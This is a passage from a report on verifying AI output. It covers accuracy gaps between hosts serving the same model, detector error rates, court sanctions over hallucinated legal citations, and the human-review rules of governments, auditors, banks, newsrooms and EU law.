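The differences remained a year later, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index, which compares each host with a copy of the official weights that the firm runs itself. It covers calls to software tools, hard science questions and recall from long documents. For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22 per cent on tool calls, compared with 37 per cent for the reference copy. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest limits on output length got at most half the reference copy's score on the science questions, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error.

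Compression is only one possible cause of such gaps. Artificial Analysis also lists faulty handling of tool calls, shorter context windows and lower reasoning effort than the customer requested. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, traced many complaints about Kimi K2 Thinking to hosts or users choosing the wrong randomness settings. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, links failed tool calls in Kimi K2 to outdated chat templates, which arrange a conversation into the text the model receives. A low score therefore shows that a host has a problem but doesn't identify the cause.

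Moonshot's remedy is a public testing tool. The early version, which EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes, sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares its tool calls with those from the official service. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents a broader version with six tests. One uses competition mathematics with up to 98,304 tokens per answer, because short tests miss damage caused by quantisation. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics cards each, which is more computing than most customers will want to do. A customer can still send a few dozen of its own tasks to two hosts and compare the answers.

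The Apertus team measured the speed of its 70B model at five hosts but could not compare answer quality, because most of its tests need token probabilities that several hosts don't provide. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a way to detect a host that sells 8-bit or 4-bit weights as 16-bit, using statistical summaries that the host releases. The method worked well for 3B and 7B models. For a 1.5B model at 8 bits, with the false-alarm rate held at 1 per cent, it caught only 11 per cent of substitutions on mathematics and 4 per cent on code.

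### The errors that get through

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 are wrong. A detector catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10 per cent of the correct ones. It flags 160 wrong answers and 80 correct ones, so 240 need further checking. The other 760 pass, and 40 of them, or 5.3 per cent, are wrong.

If e is the original error rate, d the share of errors the detector catches and f the share of good answers it wrongly flags, the error rate among the answers that pass is:

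e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The table keeps f at 10 per cent and varies the other two.

| Wrong among 1,000 | Errors caught | Answers passed | Wrong among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 865 | 10 (1.2%) |
| 200 | 80% | 760 | 40 (5.3%) |
| 200 | 60% | 800 | 80 (10.0%) |
| 400 | 80% | 620 | 80 (12.9%) |

If compression doubles the model's errors from 200 to 400, the same detector lets through twice as many. Real detectors may also do worse than 80 per cent. On the figures from *Second Guess*, about 40 per cent of the original answers were wrong, and more than a quarter of the answers that passed were still wrong. An organisation can find its own values of d and f only by marking a set of its own answers, and it needs to repeat this after changing the model, the compression or the type of task.

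A second detector with the same performance would cut the 40 remaining errors to 8 if it failed independently of the first, leaving 1.2 per cent of the passed answers wrong. But if the first detector was semantic entropy, many of the 40 will be answers that the model repeats every time, and another check based on the model's own confidence may miss them too. In the worst case, the second detector catches none of the 40 and flags 72 more correct answers, which raises the error rate among the passed answers from 5.3 to 5.8 per cent. Checking the passed answers against the price list, or having people review a random sample of them, would do more good than a second measure of the model's confidence.

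## What courts require of lawyers who use AI

Lawyers who file a document in court are responsible for everything in it, including anything a language model wrote. Judges in the United States and England have applied this duty to lawyers who cited cases that do not exist. In published decisions, they have explained who must check a filing, what it must be checked against, and what happens if nobody does. Few other fields have applied their review rules in public so often.

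### The duty to read what you cite

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure long predates chatbots. Under the rule, a lawyer who presents a document to a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports the document's legal arguments or that there is a serious argument for changing the law.

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two nearby states, explained what a reasonable inquiry means when a lawyer's research comes from ChatGPT. A lawyer had searched for a case to support a point she thought uncontroversial and found nothing. She then asked ChatGPT, which she considered reliable because it had once helped her search for an antique furniture key. It supplied a case, which she cited without reading. The case did not exist, and it was one of only two court decisions cited in her brief.

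The judges held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, because they saw no other way for a lawyer to be sure that an argument rests on existing law. They referred the lawyer in the case to the court's disciplinary panel and ordered her to give her client a copy of the ruling, translated into Korean if necessary.

The American Bar Association, the largest national organisation of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 in 2024. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells US legal data, the opinion tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI. It makes the amount of verification depend on the tool and the task, without setting a fixed amount. This is more flexible than *Park v. Kim* but compatible with it. A lawyer may need to check less when using a model to tidy up an internal timeline than when filing a brief, but must still read every case the brief cites.

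Buying a specialist tool does not remove the duty. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time despite using retrieval. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal database Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the appeals court warned that even tools from trusted legal companies can still make errors.

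### The wider duty in England

English judges have set out a similar duty that also covers advice to clients. Sharp and Johnson (2025), in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. These sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible when they rely on a trainee's work.

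The case began as a dispute about temporary housing. A trainee barrister cited five cases that did not exist, one of which had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. The law centre that had hired her did not normally check barristers' citations. When the council's solicitor could not find the cases, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre sent it to him. At an earlier hearing, another judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and had referred the matter to their regulators.

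The barrister denied using AI tools, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. Sharp and Johnson concluded that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because a short hearing could not easily settle the facts. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that they made the same decision about a lawyer in a second case heard alongside hers.

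Sharp and Johnson also required heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms, who don't handle the documents themselves, to take practical steps to make sure that everyone understands their obligations when using AI. In future cases of this kind, the court can ask whether they did so.

### Three AI reviews and no human check

In February 2026, in the New York trademark dispute *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered judgment against a company because its lawyer, Steven Feldman, had repeatedly filed false citations. Feldman had relied on automated review instead of reading the cases.

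Feldman's first brief, filed in June 2025, cited 60 cases, and 14 of them did not exist. A lawyer for another defendant noticed the problem within two days. He also found eight real cases that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them.

Feldman said under oath that he had found cases through Google and vLex, a legal search service with some AI features. He then ran some of his arguments through vLex, put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and ran it through AI again. He did not check the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or its competitor Lexis at a bar association library, but said he had not had time to go.

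Feldman said the false citations must have been introduced during the automated checks. Failla did not believe him and concluded that he had used AI to generate them. She added that he would have broken Rule 11 even if his account were true, because he had cited cases without reading them. Since his account is unreliable, the case cannot be used to judge how well any of these tools detect errors. But under the ruling, running a brief through AI several times does not satisfy a lawyer's duty to read the cases cited.

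Even a brief human check would probably have revealed the problem. If someone had looked up five of the 60 cases at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 14 fakes would have been about 75 per cent. If only one of the 60 had been fake, the chance of finding it would have been about 8 per cent. A lawyer has to look up every case to be sure of finding a single fake.

The client lost its case because of the first brief and what Feldman submitted after it. Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. In his written answer, he quoted an article about an earlier court decision but attributed the quotation to the decision itself. He then filed another brief citing a case that did not exist, although the correct citation was in one of his own earlier letters.

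Before choosing the penalty, Failla considered five factors: whether Feldman had acted in bad faith, how much harm he had caused, whether there was a pattern, whether he had corrected the errors and whether he was likely to repeat them. All five counted against him. She entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on its defence. She also allowed the lawyer who had found the errors to apply for legal fees from Feldman.

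The default judgment fell on the client because the law treats a lawyer's acts as the client's own. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client's likely remedy is to sue the lawyer for malpractice. An organisation that hires outside lawyers therefore has reason to ask how they check their citations.

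### Why the penalties differ

In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided in March 2026, the Seventh Circuit gave only a public admonishment to an immigration lawyer whose brief cited two nonexistent cases and included a false quotation. She denied using AI and said she had probably copied the passage from an older brief she could no longer find. The judges found it plausible that she had not used AI, because the errors were few and mostly supported an undisputed point. She also apologised and took responsibility.

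She was treated more leniently than the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that those lawyers at first stood by at least six invented decisions. They also submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had written too.

| Case | False citations | What the lawyers did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | At least six invented cases | Defended them and submitted fake copies | $5,000 penalty |
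| *Park v. Kim*, 2024 | One of two cited cases | Admitted using ChatGPT | Referral to disciplinary panel |
| *Ayinde*, 2025 | Five invented cases | Called them cosmetic errors | £2,000 each from barrister and law centre, referral to regulators |
| *Flycatcher*, 2026 | 14 of 60 cited cases | Filed more false citations | Default judgment |
| *Dec v. Mullin*, 2026 | Two invented cases and a quotation | Apologised and took responsibility | Admonishment |

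The lawyer's response matters, but so do the number of false citations and the court. Sharp and Johnson wrote that admonishment alone would be enough only in exceptional circumstances, so an English court might have treated the lawyer in *Dec* more severely. The Seventh Circuit has also been stricter than it was in *Dec*. *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that about two months later it fined another immigration lawyer $5,000 for two briefs full of ChatGPT fabrications. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to Vaquill, the judges wrote that an early apology and disclosure of the AI use might have reduced the penalty.

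Lawyers who didn't know a citation was false have only a limited defence. Failla explained that a judge who imposes sanctions on their own initiative must find bad faith, but that bad faith includes conscious avoidance. A lawyer who realises that a citation is probably false and deliberately doesn't check it can be acting in bad faith. As warnings about AI become more familiar, lawyers will find it harder to claim they didn't know the risk. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which a judge wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course.

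The judges in *Dec* also remarked that checking citations is easier than ever, because lawyers can submit an entire brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis. Unlike a chatbot asked to review the brief, the software looks up each citation in a collection of real cases. This is a useful first check, but it does not replace reading the cases.

Court cases have another safeguard that most workplaces lack, an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes. In *Flycatcher*, the opponent found mistakes within two days. In *Dec*, the government's lawyers missed the false citations, and the judges mildly criticised them for it. According to the National Law Review, the decision does not create a formal duty to check an opponent's brief.

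### What a count of 2,184 cases can show

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-hallucinated material. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill. The total was 1,455 on 17 May, so the database gained 729 cases in less than five months, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin added later.

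Charlotin includes a case if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated content. He also includes some cases where the use of AI was only alleged, and he asks readers to send in cases he has missed, so the total is not a count of lawyers punished for using AI. Vaquill's analysis of the US entries is clearer.

| US entries in the database | Number |
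|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Entries involving a lawyer | 587 |
| Lawyer entries from 2023 | 4 |
| Lawyer entries from 2024 | 14 |
| Lawyer entries from 2025 | 207 |
| Lawyer entries from 2026, to October | 361 |
| Lawyer entries with a professional sanction | 116 |

About 59 per cent of the US entries involve people without a lawyer. Only a fifth of the entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. In the 158 lawyer entries with a sum of more than one dollar, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These sums include legal fees as well as fines.

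The database is good evidence that the problem is widespread and continues despite years of publicity. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026) cited the database's total of 239 cases involving US lawyers and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". But the database cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many errors go unnoticed. If judges and opposing lawyers became twice as good at spotting fake cases, the number of entries could double even if lawyers made no more mistakes than before.

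The database also contains little information about which models produced the errors. It lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 lawyer entries (79 per cent). ChatGPT is the most common of the named tools, and about 30 to 40 entries name products sold to lawyers. These cases are therefore not evidence about compressed models.

The duty to check does not depend on the model, so a law firm that runs a 4-bit model on its own laptop must still read every case it cites. Such a model may also invent more cases than a large one. A model must recall or look up each citation, and the tests described earlier found that small models recall fewer facts and that compression can erase some of them. This is an inference from those tests, and no court has compared the models.

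### Should lawyers have to disclose their use of AI?

Some courts have added special rules on AI, while others rely on existing duties. The special rules vary widely. The first three rules in the table come from a footnote in *Park v. Kim*, and the fourth is from a judge in the Southern District of New York.

| Court | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, proposal only | Filers certify that they did not use generative AI, or that a human checked all the text it produced |
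| Eastern District of Texas | Lawyers may use AI but must verify what it produces |
| Eastern District of Missouri | People representing themselves may not use generative AI to draft filings |
| One judge in New York | AI is allowed, but filers must certify that they have verified every cited source |

The Second Circuit judges considered rules on AI use unnecessary for lawyers, who should already know that their filings must be accurate. The Fifth Circuit later decided not to adopt its proposed rule. A rule that repeats Rule 11 adds no new duty, and lawyers are more likely to make mistakes when different judges have different rules. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) lists the rules of individual judges in a table that covers New York alone.

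Disclosure is also difficult because lawyers may not know that they have used AI. The barrister in *Ayinde* pointed out that search engines show AI summaries, and even the proofreading program Grammarly appears in Charlotin's database, according to Social Science Space. If a disclosure rule covers every such program, almost every filing will need a disclosure and judges will learn very little from it, but a rule that covers only chatbots will miss errors from other sources. The lawyers in both *Ayinde* and *Dec* denied using AI tools, so a rule that depended on their disclosure might not have led anyone to check.

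The argument for special rules is stronger for people without a lawyer. They account for most of the US cases in the database, and many may not have known about Rule 11 or that a chatbot can invent a judgment. A short warning on a court form could help them. A certification could also help a judge establish that someone knew about the duty and ignored it.

Requiring lawyers to certify their citations makes more sense than requiring them to disclose the tool they used. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The requirement applies whether a false case comes from a chatbot, a search engine or an old brief. Courts can also impose certification specifically on lawyers who have already broken the rules. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit required a sanctioned firm to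 certify its filings for two years.

However, a lawyer can sign a certification without reading the cases. The database also does not show which approach works better, because it does not record how many filings each court receives.

### Real citations and wrong arguments

Confirming that a case exists does not show that it supports the argument. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), two lawyers included more than 24 fake citations in their filings. They also cited cases that did not contain the quoted words or did not support the point, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*.

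Deleting fake cases from a filing may not be enough to correct it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The judge ruled that this was not a correction and called it a cover-up. Anyone who deletes a fake citation also needs to find a real source for the claim or delete the claim too.

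*Ayinde* contained an error of this kind that attracted less attention than the five fake cases. The barrister wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 requires a council to provide temporary accommodation while it reviews a homelessness decision. The section exists and covers accommodation during a review, but its wording is that the council "may" provide it, not that it must. Anyone who read the section could have seen the mistake, but software that checks only whether a citation exists would have missed it.

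Even reading every source will not catch an error in the reasoning. A brief might accurately quote a decision that five days' notice was enough to evict a business, then argue that five days must also be enough for a family. The decision and the quotation are real, but the argument wrongly treats a family like a business. A reader who doesn't know housing law could easily miss this, as readers in the earlier experiments missed errors that depended on knowing the rules. A judge would probably just reject the argument. Nothing about it would suggest that a language model had written it, so the case would be unlikely to appear in Charlotin's database.

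## What governments, auditors, banks and publishers require

Lawyers have to read every case they cite. Other professions have their own rules for checking work, some written for AI and some much older. The rules differ in which outputs trigger a review, who does the reviewing, what the reviewer must do, what must be recorded and who is responsible for errors. They also differ in legal force, from EU law to official guidance that creates no duties.

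### What Oregon tells state employees to check

Since June 2026, most Oregon state agencies have had to plan human review for their uses of generative AI. The state's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires a responsible person to confirm that the output is correct and suitable for its purpose, and to be willing to stand behind it.

For low-risk internal work, the reviewer concentrates on names, dates, amounts, thresholds, references to policies, citations, and any conclusions or recommendations. The reviewer has to verify only the facts that would cause harm if they were wrong. For the software invoice from the beginning of this report, the reviewer would look up the £45 price, the 10 per cent discount and the ten-licence threshold, then recalculate the total. Oregon's list does not mention recalculation, but it is the only way to verify a total such as £550.80, which appears in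 no source document.

Each agency must put in writing what its reviewers check, who may review and who gives final approval. A log of reviews is optional. Often an ordinary step, such as signing a document or closing a support ticket, counts as the review. This saves paperwork, but a signature doesn't show which facts the reviewer checked.

For repetitive work, such as extracting text from scanned documents, checking a sample of the output may be enough, though Oregon does not set a sample size. Before releasing anything, the reviewer should be willing to take responsibility if it is wrong.

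Checks become stricter as the risk increases. The State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026) classes a use as higher-risk if it has a public audience, involves confidential data, or could affect people's rights or safety. These uses need a testing plan, a monitoring plan, and approval from the state's chief information officer. A policy summary can therefore become higher-risk just because an agency puts it on a public website. At every risk level, Oregon prohibits AI from making decisions without appropriate human review.

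The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) excludes predictive text and the results of web search engines. It apparently would not cover an Oregon employee who copied a false date from an AI summary in search results, the kind of summary the barrister in *Ayinde* mentioned.

### Checking for what is missing

British Columbia has a shorter rule. The B.C. government's *Policy on the use of generative AI* requires public employees to review outputs to make sure they are accurate, complete and up to date. The B.C. government's *How to review generative AI outputs* lists much the same details to check as Oregon's document and adds statistics and quotations. It also lists sources to compare them with, such as original documents, official websites and peer-reviewed publications. Because links in an output may be dead or lead to unrelated material, employees have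 to check that each source is real, relevant and reliable. The person who used the tool does all of these checks, with no second reviewer and no log.

The New Zealand government's *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI* recommends a second reader. In its example, an official uses AI to summarise a long public document for a website, tells their manager and asks a colleague to review the summary. Before publishing it, the official also checks that it is accurate, culturally appropriate and not missing important context.

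Checking each fact in a summary cannot reveal missing context. For example, a document might offer a grant to all households except those already receiving another benefit, and the summary might leave out the exception. Every name, date and amount in the summary may be right, but some readers will still apply for a grant they cannot get. Someone has to read the original to find the omission.

Reviewers also need to know the subject. A Canadian government tip sheet, GCcollab's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work* (2024), tells federal employees not to generate material they lack the expertise to verify. A manager who doesn't know the VAT rule would therefore be barred from using AI in the training-course example. Under Oregon's rule, the same manager could accept responsibility in good faith and still approve the wrong total.

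### How auditors trace a figure to its evidence

Auditors had to show how they reached their conclusions long before language models existed. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets binding standards for firms that audit listed companies. Its documentation standard, AS 1215, requires records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit work out what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Firms must keep them for seven years.

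Auditors trace figures in two directions. To check that a recorded payment of £583.20 is genuine, an auditor goes from the accounts back to the invoice, the order and the price list. To check that nothing is missing from the accounts, the auditor starts with orders or delivery notes and looks for the matching entries.

Both directions are also useful for checking a model's summary. A reviewer can find inventions by tracing each statement in the summary back to the document, and omissions, such as the exception to the grant, by going from the document to the summary. Someone who does only the first check will approve a summary that is accurate but misleading.

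Another PCAOB standard, AS 1220, requires an engagement quality review by an experienced auditor from outside the audit team. The reviewer is normally a partner and usually cannot have led either of the client's two previous audits. The reviewer discusses the team's most significant judgments with its members and examines the related documents, but must not make decisions for the team. The firm cannot let the client use the audit report until the reviewer approves.

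The quality reviewer does not repeat all the detailed checks. If a junior auditor copied a false figure from a model's summary, the team's own supervisors would have to catch it, unless it affected a major judgment. An organisation that adopts independent review therefore also needs someone to trace figures to their sources.

### What replaced SR 11-7, and what it leaves out

For 15 years, the main US guidance on checking banks' models was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative AI on the grounds that it is new and changing rapidly. Neither document is therefore a current US rule for checking a language model's output.

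The new guidance covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. Validation of such a model, which normally takes place before its first use, has three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness.* Validators examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's estimates with what happened. If a model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 loans and there were 320, the bank would look for the reason and might have to rebuild the model.
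- Ongoing monitoring, to find out whether the model still works when customers, products or markets change.

The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. They do not need to belong to a separate department, because the regulators consider the rigour of the review more important than the organisation's structure.

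The guidance is voluntary and mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A language model that the guidance doesn't cover can still affect one that it does. Suppose a 4-bit language model reads payslips and passes the applicants' incomes to a statistical credit-scoring model. The guidance covers only the scoring model, but testing that model can include checking the quality of its inputs. A careful validator would therefore compare a sample of the extracted incomes with the payslips.

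In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it planned to request information on banks' use of AI. In November it issued a framework for its examiners, along with an introduction, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI, including ordinary systems. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge risk by the possible consequences of a failure, the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight, not by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

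According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC warns of hallucinations about fees, rates and account status, and suggests verifying outputs where an error could have a high impact. A bank has the same legal obligations to its customers whether an employee or a chatbot quotes the wrong fee.

According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), human overseers also need enough information, authority and practical ability to step in, and validating a model once may not be enough if its answers vary or its supplier changes it. A host's switch from 16-bit to 4-bit weights would be one such change, though the OCC does not give this example.

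This framework also adds no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It may still influence how banks behave. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported in October that US regulators were already asking banks whether people were still involved in key decisions and whether the banks could audit what their AI agents had done.

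### Newsrooms and journals

The Associated Press (AP) has gradually allowed its journalists to use AI for more tasks. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* introduced its original standards, under which journalists could not use chatbots to create publishable content. They had to treat AI output as unvetted source material, according to The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI*. Journalists therefore had to confirm a chatbot's claims elsewhere. AP's *Updates to generative AI standards* later allowed a model to suggest headlines for some stories, with an editor reviewing each one.

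The latest revision of AP's AI newsroom guidelines dates from July 2026. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), summarising a report by Digwatch, lists early research, translation, transcription, document summaries and headlines among the permitted uses. A journalist must review every AI output, and AI cannot replace fact-checking or source verification. Reviewing a fluent translation is therefore not enough unless someone has also confirmed its claims.

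Medical journals rely more on authors to check AI output. The recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) require authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper. Authors should review and edit the output carefully, because it can sound authoritative while being wrong, incomplete or biased. A chatbot cannot be listed as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The recommendations bind authors only when a journal adopts them.

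JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, updated its AI policy in 2026. The policy covers when and how to disclose AI use, and why some uses are forbidden. According to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), authors remain responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit.

AP has a journalist it employs do the check, whereas a journal relies on authors, who want their paper published. Peer reviewers may notice an invented reference, but journals do not usually expect them to look up every citation.

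### EU law and the NIST profile

The EU AI Act (2024) is the only statute among these rules. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score people's credit or mark exams. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system.

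Article 14 also mentions automation bias. Developers must supply the system in a way that lets overseers remain aware that they may be prone to it. Awareness may not be enough, since even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice contained errors.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For most other high-risk uses, the Act does not specify a number of reviewers or a method of checking.

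The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery or medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028. Even then, Article 14 will not cover most office work, such as checking an invoice or summarising a report.

Article 50 of the Act requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so publishers have a legal reason to keep evidence of their reviews.

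The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary advice in its *Generative AI Profile* (2024). It defines "confabulation" as false or erroneous content that a system presents confidently, including outputs that contradict the prompt or the system's own earlier statements. NIST also warns that a system may invent reasoning or citations to support its answer, which can make people trust the answer more. It recommends checking sources and citations before and during a system's use.

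### The rules side by side

The table compares the main rules, with their legal force in the first column.

| Rule and force | What triggers review | Who reviews | What they must do | What goes on record | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon: binding on most state agencies | Generative AI output, before release or a decision | A person the agency has approved | Check key facts, citations and conclusions | A written review plan; a log is optional | The reviewer and the agency |
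| British Columbia: binding on public employees | Any generative AI output | The user | Check accuracy, completeness and currency | Nothing specified | The user |
| New Zealand: guidance | Use of generative AI, with more controls at high risk | The user and, in the published example, a colleague | Check accuracy and missing context | Left to the agency | The user and the agency |
| PCAOB audit standards: binding on audit firms | Every audit of a listed company | The team's supervisors and an independent quality reviewer | Examine the evidence and challenge major judgments | Detailed papers, kept for seven years | The lead partner and the firm |
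| SR 26-2 for US banks: voluntary, excludes generative AI | Statistical models, according to their importance | Objective experts | Validate and monitor the model | A list of models and supporting documents | The bank |
| OCC framework: for examiners, no new duties | Depends on the consequences of failure | People able to step in | Verify outputs where the impact is high | Enough to reconstruct significant actions | The bank |
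| AP: newsroom rule | Every AI output | A journalist | Review the output; verify sources and facts | Nothing specified in published summaries | The journalist |
| ICMJE: voluntary until a journal adopts it | AI use in a submitted paper | The authors | Review and edit the output | Disclosure to the journal | The authors |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: law, not yet in application | High-risk uses | People the organisation assigns | Monitor, interpret and, if necessary, override | Automatic logs, for at least six months | The developer and the organisation using the system |
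| NIST profile: voluntary | Generative AI, according to risk | Left to the organisation | Test the system and verify its citations | Suggested documentation | The organisation |

"Binding" has several meanings in the table. The EU can fine companies that break the AI Act, and the PCAOB can discipline audit firms. Oregon, British Columbia and AP have rules that bind their staff, as any employer's rules do. An organisation can make voluntary guidance binding by writing it into a contract.

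Almost every rule makes someone responsible, but only the audit standards require enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct the check. If a false date appears in a British Columbia document, the government knows which employee was responsible but may not be able to find out whether that employee looked up the date. The OCC comes closest to the audit standard with its suggestion, described in National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, that banks should consider keeping records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. Those records still would not show what a human reviewer checked.

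### A failed review in Australia

Australia's employment department agreed to pay the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. One was a book he had never come across, attributed to a law professor he knew of. The report also contained an invented quotation from a real court judgment and misspelled the judge's name.

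Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee and supplied a corrected version, which the department published in October. In that version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, a large cloud model, for part of the work. It did not confirm that the model had produced the false references. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

It is not publicly known who at Deloitte reviewed the report or what they checked. Either nobody looked up the false references, or someone did and missed the problem. The department also published the report without noticing the false references.

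The errors were in names, citations and quotations, which Oregon's and British Columbia's lists are meant to catch. The corrected version omitted 14 of the 141 entries in the original reference list. Someone who looked up ten of the original entries at random would have had about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one of those 14.

An independent senior reviewer might have missed the invented sources, since the quality reviewer in an audit concentrates on major judgments. Audit standards did not apply to this consulting report anyway, but keeping working papers, as auditors do, would have been more useful than a senior review. If the authors had needed to file a copy of every source behind a claim, they would have found that they had no copies of the invented ones.

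Rudge also noticed that the corrected version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones. He concluded that the original claims had not been based on any particular evidence. The lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* had made a similar mistake. A proper correction starts by checking whether any evidence supports the claim. Someone who looks for new sources for a sentence that is already written can easily overlook evidence against it.

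Deloitte lost part of its fee over the errors, and the department had published a flawed report. The contract let the department recover some money but did not prevent the errors, which an outside expert found because he happened to know the field.

### Whether any rule mentions small or compressed models

None of these rules requires more or less human review for small or compressed models. Oregon and the EU base their requirements mainly on how people use the system, and the OCC tells examiners to look at consequences instead of technical sophistication. A 4-bit 7B model that screens job applicants in the EU will therefore need the same kind of oversight as a much larger one.

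Oregon's draft policy, *Responsible Usage of Artificial Intelligence*, which agencies received for comment, defined a foundation model as having at least tens of billions of parameters. The final policy omits that figure. The draft would probably still have covered small models, because its definition of generative AI set no minimum size. Running a model locally does not exempt state employees from the final policy, which bars them from using unapproved AI systems for work.

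The EU AI Act has a threshold based on the computation used in training, but it does not affect Article 14. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its maker then has additional duties. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Qwen2.5 7B, with about 18 trillion tokens, that gives:

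6 × 7 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 7.6 × 10²³

This is about a thirteenth of the threshold, so the maker of such a model would probably avoid the additional duties. An employer that used the model to screen applicants would still have to provide human oversight.

NIST's profile mentions distillation and compression only because smaller models may use less energy when they run. It doesn't discuss whether compression makes confabulation more common.

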